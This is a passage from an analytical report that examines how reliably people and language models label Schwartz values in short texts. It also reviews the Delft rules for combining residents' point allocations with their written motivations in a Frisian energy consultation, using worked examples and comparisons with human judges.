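| Kostina and colleagues | 12 interviews | 6 experts | Pick the most prominent values, grouped into 10 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.389 |
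| Scharfbillig and colleagues | 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages | 66 values researchers, usually 2 per text | Mark passages with 19 values | Alpha 0.486, or 0.546 with 10 values |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | 1,000 short Russian texts | 12 annotators, 2 per text | Choose one of 10 values | 62.4%, kappa 0.582 |

Kappa and alpha both correct for chance, so 0 is roughly the agreement that random labelling would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Russian study, chance alone would produce agreement on about 10% of the texts, which gives

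$$\kappa=\frac{0.624-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 0.58$$

The rows aren't directly comparable because each figure depends heavily on the task. The students who read the Frisian motivations could give each text several value labels or none, but Fleiss' kappa assumes each reader gives exactly one, so the result depends on how one converts sets of labels into single ones. The students could also choose several emotions per text, and kappa for emotion was just as low (0.004). For sentiment and topic, where they gave a single answer, kappa was 0.17 and 0.51.

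The students also worked with general values adapted from Schwartz, whereas Kaptein's annotators drew up their list from the motivations. The 0.014 figure is therefore not an estimate of how reliable the Delft labels are. It still suggests that it is hard to label such short texts reliably with a ready-made list.

The rank correlation for social media posts probably understates how much raters agreed. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so most ratings are zero. If two raters each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The correlation is undefined if either rater sees no values, so Epstein and colleagues had to leave out such posts, even when both raters gave only zeros and agreed perfectly. On the original scale, a typical rater was 1.1 points away from the average of the others. The gap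 was largest for caring and humility (1.6 points each) and smallest for personal security (0.4), perhaps only because raters seldom saw that value.

The two highest figures in the table probably overstate agreement on typical texts, because they come from texts chosen for clarity. Chetvergov and colleagues began with about 43,000 texts that two language models had both labelled, kept the third on which the models agreed, and then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. Even on these texts, two people picked different values more than a third of the time.

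Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where two annotators had marked largely the same passage, so their figures exclude cases where only one annotator saw a value. The annotators were researchers who had studied values. They trained with flashcards and followed a guide that the team kept updating for almost a year. Their alpha, a measure of agreement, still fell below the commonly used threshold of 0.667. Scharfbillig and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was only about 0.1 higher than non-experts'.

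Part of that training taught annotators to choose the value a text states most directly over one it only implies. This makes labels more consistent, but it can also make them less accurate about what the writer cares about. A resident may write about money because it seems the respectable argument to make to a municipality, and only hint at what they care about more.

### Whether disagreement means error

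A text can express two values, but the annotators in the Russian study had to choose one. Two people who both saw security and conformity in a sentence would count as disagreeing if they ranked the two differently, even if neither had misread it. If every text had exactly one correct label, each disagreement would involve at least one wrong label, and at least 376 of the study's 2,000 labels, or about 19%, would be wrong. Readers who agree can also both be wrong, because they can make the same wrong assumption about a writer.

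If a minority of unclear texts caused most of the disagreements, annotators would tend to depart from the reference label on the same texts. In the Russian study they hardly did. Annotators matched the reference label 78% of the time, so if their matches had been independent of each other, both would have matched it on about 609 of the 1,000 texts. Both matched it on 611. (This comparison is arithmetic on the published totals, not a finding of the paper.) Knowing that one annotator departed from the reference therefore barely helps predict whether the other did. Either careless slips or lasting differences between readers could produce this pattern. A researcher could tell these apart by having the same people relabel the same texts some weeks later.

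However, selecting clear texts may have removed most of the differences between them. Homayounirad and colleagues found that the wording of less carefully selected arguments does help predict disagreement. They used a collection of 9,324 arguments, focused on eight values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common, and trained models to predict whether these four would disagree about a value.

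They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the contested cases and raises few false alarms (1 is perfect). The best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking whether the predictions differed worked much worse, with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. This is plausible, since an error in predicting any one of the four annotators' labels can create or hide a disagreement. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the method that predicts disagreement directly could use training data balanced with paraphrased examples.

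There is also good evidence of lasting differences between readers. Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a person holds the value predicts how readily they see it in other people's posts. If a reader who cares about achievement sees it everywhere, their label may correctly describe how a post strikes them, but as evidence about the writer it is biased towards the reader's own values.

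If readers differ in stable ways, a model should be able to learn how a particular person reads. To find informative questions, Epstein and colleagues had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and selected 25 combinations of post and value that best captured how raters differ. Each participant in the main study then answered those 25 questions, and a second model combined the answers with a language model's ratings to predict what that person would see in a new post. The average rank correlations with an individual's ratings were:

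| Compared with one person's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, further trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The model that also uses the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

The gain from 0.294 to 0.334 suggests that some disagreement is systematic, but part of the gain may come from the second model's additional training data rather than the 25 answers. That model learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with the 600 used to train GPT-4o further. The trained GPT-4o's predictions approximate an average, which usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other because it leaves out their peculiarities. Its score of 0.294 therefore doesn't show that it understands posts better than people do.

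Dobrinoiu and colleagues ran a similar test on the Frisian motivations. They told Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which sentiment, emotion, argument and topic an annotator had found in a text, and asked it to predict which values the same annotator would find there. Its average F1 score rose from 0.22 without this information to 0.35 when it had both this information and the annotator's annotations of nine similar texts. The best score was 0.44, for predicting the labels of the student annotator who knew the most about value theory.

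With five students and 50 texts, this is only weak evidence that a person's other readings help predict their value labels. The method is also awkward in practice, because the annotator must answer four other questions about a text before the model can predict the value they see in it, and asking them for the value would be quicker. The 25 questions in the social media study are more practical, since each person answers them only once.

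### What language models get wrong

Most of the value labels in a large consultation would probably have to come from a model, so the Delft group trained a classifier on the Frisian labels. Chetvergov and colleagues give the most detailed account of the mistakes to expect. They tested 21 language models on their 1,000 texts and analysed the 20 that reliably returned usable answers. Each model ranked its top three values for each text.

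On average, the models ranked the reference value first 68% of the time and among the first three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked it first 86% of the time, more often than the human annotators chose it. Two other language models had chosen the reference labels, so the score partly measures how alike language models are and doesn't show that Gemma judges values better than people do. On the 611 texts where both human annotators had independently confirmed the reference, the models' average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 71%.

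About half of the errors were between neighbours on Schwartz's circle of values, which places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Random errors with the same overall preference for certain labels would have put about a quarter there. Several of the confusions went mostly in one direction:

| Reference value | Value chosen instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
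|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

In the clearest cases, models labelled concern for everyone as kindness between individuals, or labelled a text about following rules as being about the safety those rules would bring. The prompt gave the models only the names of the values, whereas the human annotators had definitions and examples. Some of these errors may therefore come from using the everyday meaning of a word like "benevolence", and better instructions might remove them.

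When a researcher adds up labels over many texts, confusions that run in both directions partly cancel out, but one-way confusions accumulate. Across all the models, predicted labels overstated the group of values that Schwartz calls openness to change by almost five percentage points. In a consultation, a bias like this could move a value up or down a whole population's ranking, even if most individual labels were nearly right.

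A correction worked out for one model may not suit another. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their mistakes than models from different families.

#### Whether models are unsure where people are

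A model that makes mistakes would still be useful if it were unsure about the same cases as people, since a researcher could send those cases to a human. Kostina and colleagues tested this with four models on their 12 interviews. They compared each model's choice of the three most important values with the majority view of the six experts. They measured uncertainty by asking the same question with four prompts, once with the whole interview and once in segments, and recording how much the answers varied.

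The best model, Qwen3-30B, scored an F1 of 57 out of 100. An individual expert scored 58 against the majority of the other experts. The model was worse than the experts at ordering the three values, scoring 37 on a measure of ranking where experts averaged 52. This matters for the Delft approach, which is meant to produce a ranking. The weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored an F1 of 25, lower than the score of about 30 expected from choosing three of the ten values at random.

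The models' uncertainty matched the experts' disagreement less well. The correlation between the values on which a model's answers varied and those on which experts disagreed was 0.46 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the others. Answers from Qwen3 and Llama also varied less than the experts' did, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The DeepSeek model's answers varied almost exactly as much as the experts' did, but it chose the wrong values and its answers varied on the wrong ones. The total amount of variation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has recognised that a text is ambiguous.

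Variation between prompts is also a rough stand-in for disagreement between people, because six experts have different backgrounds, whereas one model answering eight versions of a question has the same training each time. Combining three different models improved F1 by 8 to 10 points, but it might not remove a bias they share. All four models assigned security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the experts may have overlooked something, but a shared bias seems more likely, since other models also labeled conformity as security in the Russian texts.

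#### Whether the circle of values helps

Since so many errors fall between neighbouring values, a natural idea is to give a model the whole circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, did this with a classifier trained on sentences from the ValuesML corpus. A standard classifier decides about each of the 19 values separately. Theirs chooses a whole set of labels for a sentence by looking for the highest value of

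$$\sum_k y_k u_k+\sum_{i<j} y_i y_j W_{ij}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the set includes value $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds up the classifier's evidence $u_k$ for each included value, measured from the cut-off at which it would normally assign the label. The second adds a small bonus for each pair of close neighbours and subtracts a penalty for each pair from opposite sides of the circle. For example, when the classifier labelled a sentence about dominance with two caring values as well, this step removed them.

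The adjustment changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. It made the sets of labels fit Schwartz's theory better, while using an arbitrary ordering of the values instead had almost no such effect. But the F1 score only rose from 0.293 to 0.294, which is within the noise. The score was unlikely to fall much, since Yeste and Rosso only considered settings that nearly preserved it on separate data. Describing the circle to a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, raised the number of labels it assigned per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50 and lowered its F1 slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240.

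This is roughly what one should expect. The circle can cast doubt on a strange combination, such as dominance and caring, but it can't settle the more common question of which of two neighbouring values is right. For example, it only shows that benevolence and universalism are close. People also mention opposing values when they describe a dilemma, so a strong penalty on opposing labels would remove some correct ones. The five values in the Delft experiments also don't have a tested circle.

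### Majority labels and authors' labels

A majority label is a fair target when the question is how readers interpret a text. For example, a study of which values a manifesto conveys to voters doesn't need to establish what its drafters privately cared about. Even then, the full spread of labels is more informative than the majority label, which is the same whether 55% of readers or all of them associate the manifesto with security.

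Majority labels can also be reasonable when the question is about what the writer meant and the readers' mistakes are independent. If three readers each have a 78% chance of finding the right label, at least two of them will find it about 88% of the time. Mistakes aren't independent when readers share an assumption. Ten readers of the remark about wanting to be rid of the energy company may all choose self-determination, although the resident was thinking of the monthly bill. Ten more readers wouldn't help, because the remark doesn't include the resident's reason.

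In such cases only the author could settle the label, because two residents may write the same sentence for different reasons. The author could still be mistaken, or use the value's name in an unusual sense, but their answer would add information that no number of outside readers can supply.

None of the annotation studies described here had writers label their own texts. Their agreement figures therefore show how consistently outsiders label a text, not how often they are right about the writer. Epstein and colleagues mention a study by Boyd and colleagues (2015) that comes closer to measuring this. It compared values inferred from people's writing with the same people's answers to traditional questionnaires. But a questionnaire measures which values a person holds in general, and someone who generally puts security first may still have written a particular sentence about money.

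A consultation could fairly easily compare annotators' labels directly with participants' own. After writing a motivation, each participant would choose the values behind it from the list the annotators use, without seeing the annotators' labels. The comparison should include texts on which the annotators agree. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest using predicted disagreement to decide where to collect more labels or ask participants further questions, which is sensible when time is short. But that method would miss the resident with the monthly bill, because all ten readers gave the same answer.

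## Rules for combining choices with stated reasons

Even if every value label is right, a researcher still has to decide what to do when a resident's points suggest one ranking and their motivations another. Siebert and colleagues say that what people say should count for more than what they choose, and Liscio agrees in his dissertation. Four of the five Delft methods use motivations, but they differ a good deal in how much weight they give motivations relative to points.

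### Why stated reasons get priority

The priority of stated reasons rests on an account of valuing by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Some philosophers treat valuing something as a way of desiring it. Liscio and colleagues object that you can value somebody's leadership skills without wanting those skills for yourself. In Scheffler's account, as they present it, valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it, which involves both reason and emotion, and treating it as a reason when you deliberate about what to do. Scheffler's phrase for this is that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". (It has nothing to do with consequentialism, the theory that the consequences of an action determine whether it is right.)

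Siebert and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who values online privacy. She may not often talk about careless picture sharing, but when she does, we would expect her to mention privacy. She may still put social recognition first when she posts a photo of her own conference talk. But if she never treats privacy as relevant to a decision, she probably doesn't value it.

The Delft group derives its working premise from this example: if someone's choice comes from deliberating about their values, an observer can find those values in the motivation. The example doesn't support so strong a claim. If Alice never mentioned privacy, that would be good evidence about her values, but a single omission would be weak evidence. Each motivation in the energy survey comes from a single occasion and is sometimes a single word. Concluding that an unmentioned value didn't matter to a resident's choice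 requires assuming that the resident wrote down every reason they considered, but many people probably stop after the first good one.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised a different objection in 2001, arguing that moral choices come from intuition, not reasoning or deliberation. If he is right, a resident may divide the points on instinct and look for reasons afterwards. Their stated motivation would then show which reasons came to mind, but those reasons may not explain how they divided the points. Liscio and colleagues answer in a footnote that they don't aim to model how individuals make moral decisions. They focus on valuing as a deliberative process, to support participation and make it legitimate.

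This reply works when a council uses the rankings to defend its energy policy in public. The council needs reasons that residents are willing to state, and it can reasonably take residents at their word, whatever first moved them. But another footnote in the same paper places the method in descriptive ethics, which tries to find out what principles guide people. Haidt's objection still applies to that use. How serious it is depends on how well people can report what drove their choices, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

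Survey participants wrote their motivations after dividing their points, which adds a complication. If people construct their value preferences while deciding, as Liscio holds, they may still be constructing them as they write, so a motivation could express a preference that the person didn't have when they divided the points. That would be a reason to trust the motivation as the person's considered view, but also a reason not to use it to explain the points. Two of the Delft rules use motivations to reinterpret the points.

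### Counting mentions and breaking ties

The simplest rule, method M, ignores the points. It counts the motivations in which each value appears and ranks the values by that count. If a resident mentions leadership in two motivations and cost-effectiveness in one, leadership ranks first, cost-effectiveness second, and the other three values tie for last.

Ties like this are hard to avoid because people who wrote motivations have only about 2.4 value labels each on average, too few to put five values in a strict order. Method M also treats a motivation for an option given 5 points the same as one for an option given 90.

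Counting mentions also assumes more than Scheffler's account, which connects valuing something with treating it as a reason but doesn't imply that people mention a value more often the more they care about it. Someone may care more about landscape than cost, yet mention cost under four options because all four cost money, and landscape under only one because only one affects the view.

The second rule, TB (for tie-breaker), interferes least with the points because it only breaks ties in an existing ranking, such as the one from method C, which uses only the points. Where two values tie, TB ranks one above the other if at least one motivation mentions it and none mentions the other. If the motivations mention both or neither, the tie remains.

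In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a participant gives 30 points to option 1, 40 to option 2, 10 to option 3 and 20 to option 4. Method C gives cost-effectiveness 100 points, landscape 90, leadership and cooperation 80 each, and self-determination 70. If one of the participant's motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, TB breaks the tie by putting cooperation third and leadership fourth.

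This rule often applies, because under method C some values can tie with others but never beat them, as with landscape and cost-effectiveness. Breaking the tie is the least drastic way to rank such a value higher. But TB is crude because it only considers whether a value appears, so if someone mentions landscape three times and cost-effectiveness once, the two stay tied.

### Letting motivations overrule choices

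The third rule, MC, applies the premise most strongly. When a motivation mentions one value but the points rank another above it, MC treats the conflict as a mistake in the value-option matrix. It leaves the points and the label unchanged, and marks the higher-ranked value as irrelevant to the option for that resident. This is a sensible default because the matrix starts as the same rough guess for everyone, but a wrong label leads to a wrong change in the matrix.

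Liscio and colleagues define the rule in pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of a program:

1. Start from a ranking, such as the one from method C.
2. Go through the motivations one by one, and through each value that a motivation mentions.
3. Find every value that the starting ranking places above the mentioned value.
4. For the option that the motivation is about, change the matrix entry of each of those higher values to 0.
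5. When all the motivations are done, calculate the scores again from the changed matrix and sort them.

When one entry changes, a value therefore loses exactly the points the resident gave to that option. This limits the effect of a stray label on an option with few points, which method M can't do.

Step 3 affects only values ranked strictly above the mentioned one, which has an odd consequence when values tie. Suppose a resident gives all 100 points to option 2 (residents doing it themselves) and mentions self-determination. All five values tie, so no value ranks above self-determination and MC changes nothing. TB then puts self-determination first and leaves the other four tied for second.

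Now suppose the resident moves one point to large-scale generation, without explaining it. The matrix connects that option with cost-effectiveness and landscape, so these two have 100 points each and the other three values have 99. Since these two now rank above self-determination, MC removes them from option 2, which leaves them with one point each. Leadership and cooperation keep their 99, although the resident didn't mention them either. Giving a point to an option that serves cost-effectiveness and landscape has moved both values from joint second to joint last. Removing tied values as well as higher ones would prevent this jump. (Except where they come from the paper, this example and those that follow are calculated from the published rules.)

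### Comparing motivations across options

The fourth rule, MO, compares a resident's motivations with each other. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a resident who explains option 1 by leadership and option 2 by self-determination, although the matrix marks both values as relevant to both options. They infer from the first motivation that the resident ranks leadership above self-determination, and from the second the opposite.

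MO resolves the contradiction by counting each value only under the option for which the resident mentioned it. It sets the entries for self-determination under option 1 and leadership under option 2 to 0. In general, the rule applies when a resident mentioned only one of two values for one option and only the other value for a second option, but the matrix marks each value as relevant to the option for which the resident didn't mention it. The resident in the example may not have contradicted themselves. They might want the municipality to lead on wind parks and residents to decide about their own roofs, and MO fits that reading quite well.

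The rule can apply often, because options 1 and 2 count as serving all five values and together carry more than half of the labels. But used alone it has a serious flaw, because it can rank values that a person mentioned below values they didn't. Suppose the resident in the example gave 60 points to option 1 and 40 to option 2. Method C gives every value 100. MO then takes 40 points from leadership and 60 from self-determination, the two values the resident mentioned, and nothing from cost-effectiveness, landscape and cooperation. This may be why MO alone matched human judges slightly less well than method C did.

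### The order of the rules

The rules can also run in sequence. Liscio and colleagues chose the order MO, MC, TB, with each rule after the first starting from the ranking and matrix produced by the one before. Running TB last makes sense because it changes only the ranking, not the matrix. If MC ran after TB, it would recalculate the scores from the matrix and the ties would return.

The order of the other two matters more than it may seem. These are the scores of the resident who gave 60 points to option 1 for leadership and 40 to option 2 for self-determination:

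| Value | Method C | MO alone | MO, then MC | MC, then MO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Leadership | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Self-determination | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When MO runs first, it moves the mentioned values below the others. This creates the conflicts that MC acts on, and MC then removes the unmentioned values from both options. The resulting ranking is leadership, self-determination, and then the rest, which seems right for this resident. When MC runs first, there are only ties, so it changes nothing, and the flaw in MO stays in the final ranking. TB can't correct it because the remaining ties are between values that the resident never mentioned.

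Siebert and colleagues justify the order with a reason that contradicts it. They write that they start with MC, because the conflicts it deals with are more frequent, but the sequence they give starts with MO. In the later paper Liscio and colleagues drop this reason and simply report that MO first gave better results. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation*, the appendix to that paper, compare how often each order agreed with two human judges who had read residents' points and motivations:

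| Comparisons | MO, MC, TB | MC, MO, TB |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 63.0% | 62.3% |
| Second judge | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Where both judges agreed | 71.3% | 68.0% |

The judges agreed on 122 comparisons, so the gap in the last row is about four comparisons, which is weak evidence for choosing an order. The example above seems a better reason to run MO first, since it shows what goes wrong when MO doesn't run first.

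The result also depends on what one rule passes to the next. The 2022 paper mentions only the ranking. If MC took the ranking from MO but used the original matrix, self-determination would regain its 60 points for option 1 and lead with 100, ahead of leadership with 60. The resident would then appear to care most about the value behind the option that got fewer points.

### How one corrected label changes a ranking

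MC assumes that value labels are correct, so this example traces the effect of correcting one. It uses the participant from the worked example of method C, who gave 30 points to option 3 and 20 to option 4. The starting scores were 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

Suppose the participant wrote two motivations. The one for option 3, the market, is labelled "leadership". The one for option 4 is about putting all the wind turbines in one place, and an annotator labelled it "nature and landscape".

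MC first looks at option 3. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape all rank above leadership, so none of them may count there. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation lose 30 points each, and landscape loses nothing because the matrix already had a 0 for it. Under option 4, cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above landscape. Cost-effectiveness loses another 20 points, while cooperation already had a 0. The scores, in the usual order of the values, are now

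$$(50,\ 70,\ 60,\ 50,\ 30)$$

and landscape leads. It got there without gaining a single point, because the two values above it lost theirs.

Now somebody asks the participant about the second label, and the participant explains that one large site is simply cheaper. The label becomes cost-effectiveness. No value ranks above cost-effectiveness in the starting ranking, so this motivation no longer removes anything. The motivation for option 3 still takes 30 points each from cost-effectiveness and cooperation, and the pseudocode gives

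$$(70,\ 70,\ 60,\ 50,\ 30)$$

with cost-effectiveness and landscape tied for first. A correction to one label on a 20-point option has moved cost-effectiveness from joint third to joint first.

Landscape keeps its 20 points for option 4, even though the participant said they chose that option for its price. MC only removes values that rank above the one mentioned, and landscape ranks below cost-effectiveness. Correcting the label therefore restores cost-effectiveness, which the wrong label had pushed down, but doesn't remove the points for landscape, which the annotator had wrongly seen in the text.

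#### Two versions of MC

The prose description of MC in both Delft papers differs from the pseudocode. According to the prose, a conflict exists only if the higher-ranked value doesn't appear in any of the resident's motivations. The pseudocode has no such condition, so a value can lose its points for one option even if the resident mentioned it in a motivation for another.

With the original labels the two versions give the same result, because the participant didn't mention cost-effectiveness or cooperation anywhere. After the correction they differ:

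| Value | Method C | MC, original label | Corrected label, pseudocode | Corrected label, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Under the prose rule, mentioning cost-effectiveness for option 4 also protects it under option 3, so cost-effectiveness keeps all 100 points and leads by a wide margin. In the full sequence, the participant now mentions cost-effectiveness and no longer mentions landscape, so TB breaks the tie in the fourth column in favour of cost-effectiveness. Both versions then produce the same final ranking for this participant.

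For other residents, the pseudocode and the prose rule give different rankings. Suppose someone gives 60 points to the municipality taking the lead and mentions leadership, and gives 40 to large-scale generation and mentions cost-effectiveness. In the full sequence, the pseudocode ranks leadership first, cooperation and self-determination tied for second, cost-effectiveness fourth, and landscape fifth. The prose rule ranks cost-effectiveness first and leadership second.

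Neither result is convincing. It's strange for cost-effectiveness to rank below two values the resident never mentioned, and strange for it to rank above leadership when the resident explained their favourite option by leadership alone. The natural reading is that leadership comes first, cost-effectiveness second and the other values after that.

The pseudocode has a further problem when one motivation mentions two values. If the first resident had explained option 3 by both leadership and cost-effectiveness, the pseudocode would still remove cost-effectiveness from that option because it ranks above leadership, even though the resident had mentioned it. This looks like an oversight, since Liscio and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that a value the person did *not* mention is irrelevant to the option. A version that exempts from removal only the values mentioned for the same option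 would follow that justification most closely, though it would still leave the second resident with cost-effectiveness in fourth place.

It is unclear from the papers which version produced their results. Liscio and colleagues give an example in which a resident explains option 5 by cooperation and cost-effectiveness loses its entry for that option, which is consistent with both versions. Their code would show which one they used. They deposited the code with the Dutch data archive 4TU.ResearchData, under an embargo until January 2025, and the description of the deposit lists the five estimation methods and the active-learning part of the study. Anyone who wants to reuse MC should first compare the code with the two descriptions and test it on a motivation that mentions two values.

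### Values that the matrix calls irrelevant

MC and MO can only turn ones into zeros. So if a resident justifies choosing an option with a value marked irrelevant to that option in the matrix, the competing values lose points, but the mentioned value gains none.

The paper's example shows the effect if we add points to it. Suppose the resident who gave cooperation as the reason for choosing storage gave storage 60 points, and gave the other 40 to large-scale generation without a motivation. The matrix has a 0 for cooperation under both options, so cooperation starts with no points. MC removes the 60 points for storage from cost-effectiveness, landscape and self-determination, but cost-effectiveness and landscape keep 40 each from large-scale generation. TB ranks cooperation above leadership and self-determination, which also have no points, but can't raise it any further. Cooperation therefore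 comes third, although it is the only value the resident mentioned and their reason for the option that got most of their points.

In the Frisian data, 99 of the 2,098 labels, just under 5%, fall where the matrix has a 0. The number is bound to be small, because a value gets a 0 only where fewer than 20 motivations mention it. But these labels come from residents with unusual reasons, whose personal rankings would differ most from the common one. A consultation with fewer participants or a higher threshold would have more such labels.

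Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can only remove entries. The full sequence reduces the average number of ones in a person's matrix from 21 to 15.71. They consider this acceptable here, but warn that it could be harmful if the starting matrix had fewer ones. They also note that using the rules in several rounds of deliberation could empty the matrix, or let the latest round accidentally override the earlier ones. A resident who changed their mind between rounds could not restore a removed entry.

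A simpler rule would avoid several of these problems. If a resident explained an option, its points would go only to the values they mentioned for it, and the matrix would be used only for options without a usable motivation. For the resident who chose storage, cooperation would then lead with 60 points. For the one who mentioned leadership and cost-effectiveness, leadership would get 60, cost-effectiveness 40 and the other values nothing. For the participant with the corrected label, the rule and MC give the same scores before the correction. After the correction, the rule gives cost-effectiveness 70, leadership 60, landscape and cooperation 50 each, and self-determination 30, so landscape does lose the 20 points that came from the wrong label.

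The drawback is that the estimated values would depend entirely on what people happened to write. A resident who put 90 points on one option and typed a few words about money would appear to care about little besides money. Wrong labels would also cause larger errors, since they would give points to the wrong value as well as take them from the right one.

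## How the rules compare with human judges

Nobody had recorded how the residents themselves would rank the five values, so Siebert and colleagues compared their rules with the judgments of two human evaluators, who already knew the survey and something about values. Each evaluator read how a participant had divided the points and what the participant had written, then compared up to four pairs of values. For each pair, the evaluator said which value ranked higher for that participant, that the two ranked equally, or that they didn't know. Neither evaluator saw the estimated rankings or a description of the methods.

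The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons. They answered "I do not know" in 281 of these, more than a quarter, and Siebert and colleagues discarded those answers, leaving 766 comparisons. The methods don't have that option, so they return a ranking for everybody, including people about whom an informed reader thinks there is too little information to judge.

Both evaluators judged 269 of the same comparisons and gave the same answer on 122 of them, or 45.35%. The kappa is 0.247, which by a common convention counts as fair agreement. It also hints at why they disagreed, because it implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 27% of the pairs:

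$$\kappa=\frac{0.4535-0.274}{1-0.274}\approx 0.247$$

Two people who use three answers in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time. The published figures imply a lower rate for these two judges, assuming the kappa leaves out "I do not know", so they must have used the answers in different proportions. One may have called many more pairs equal, or may have favoured values that the other didn't. Calling two values equal when the other judge ranks them is a much milder disagreement than ranking them the opposite way, but the Delft papers don't report how many disagreements were of each kind.

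### Scores on the contested pairs

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the scores of every method in the first version of their paper. The last column below converts the percentages for the 122 agreed comparisons back into counts.

| Method | First judge | Second judge | Where both agreed | Matches out of 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (points only) | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 33 |
| M (motivations only) | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 84 |
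| TB (motivations break ties) | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% | 54 |
| MC (motivations overrule points) | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 73 |
| MO (motivations compared across options) | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% | 27 |
| Combined (MO, MC, TB) | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 87 |

On the agreed comparisons, the combined rule matched the judges 2.64 times as often as method C. The 2022 paper gives 3.31 for the same ratio. It reports the same numbers of judgments, so the difference presumably comes from the estimated rankings, not the judges.

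A gap of 54 comparisons out of 122 is too large to be due to chance, even though comparisons about the same participant aren't independent. But it is weaker evidence about choices in general than it seems. Guessing at random among three answers would match about 41 of the 122, and method C matched 33, partly because it produces so many ties. TB only breaks ties, and it matched the judges on 21 more comparisons, so in at least 21 cases method C had tied two values when both judges ranked one above the other.

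Many of those ties come from the value-option matrix, in which the two most popular options count as serving all five values. A reader who sees 90 points for the municipality taking the lead could guess from the points alone that leadership matters to this person. The judges could make that guess but method C couldn't, so method C's low score reflects the matrix as well as the limits of choices as evidence of values. The Delft group could have separated these two causes by asking a third evaluator to judge the same pairs from the points alone.

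The combined rule beat method M by only three comparisons. Even if these were the only comparisons on which exactly one of the two was right, an equally good rule would win all three by luck one time in eight. If there were more, method M was right on some of them, and the evidence is weaker still. The lead also depends on the order of the rules, which Liscio and colleagues chose by looking at these same judgments. With MC first, the combined rule would have matched 83 comparisons, one fewer than motivations alone.

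The test gives almost no evidence that the points add anything once somebody has labelled the motivations. Liscio and colleagues call the combined rule slightly better on this dataset and say that other data would have to confirm this.

MC alone did clearly better than method C, with 40 more matches, but worse than method M. MO did slightly worse than method C with both judges.

### What a policy-maker would conclude from each ranking

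Liscio and colleagues also averaged each value's position across participants. In the table, ">" marks a statistically significant difference in average position between neighbouring values, and "≈" marks a difference that isn't significant.

| Method | Average order |
|---|---|
| C and MO | cost-effectiveness > landscape > cooperation > self-determination ≈ leadership |
| TB | cost-effectiveness > landscape > cooperation > self-determination > leadership |
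| MC | cost-effectiveness > landscape > self-determination > leadership > cooperation |
| Combined | cost-effectiveness ≈ landscape > self-determination ≈ leadership ≈ cooperation |
| M | leadership > cost-effectiveness ≈ landscape > self-determination ≈ cooperation |

Leadership ranks last or tied for last when the ranking is based on points, but first when it is based on motivations. Liscio and colleagues didn't intend these averages as a full analysis of what the residents value, but a council that commissioned such a study would probably look at this table first, and the council's conclusions would depend heavily on the ranking method.

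Using the ranking from method C, the council would look for the cheapest plan that spares the landscape and conclude that residents care little about who is in charge. That conclusion, which also results from the matrix, would be odd, because the municipality taking the lead got more points than any other option in the survey.

Method M's ranking would lead the council to conclude that residents want it to take charge and provide clarity, while considering costs and the landscape. This fits the points for option 1 much better. But leadership probably ranks first because more residents mention it, which doesn't mean it matters most to each of them. A participant writes at most one motivation per option, so the 349 leadership labels under option 1 should come from 349 different people, about 40% of those who wrote anything. Cost-effectiveness has more labels in total (509 against 458 for leadership),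 but they are spread over all six options, and some residents must have mentioned cost several times.

Under MC, residents would appear to want mostly cheap energy and an unspoilt landscape, and after that to prefer deciding for themselves over being led. Cooperation drops from third place under method C to last. It has the fewest labels of the five values, and it ranked third largely because method C gave it points for options that count as serving it.

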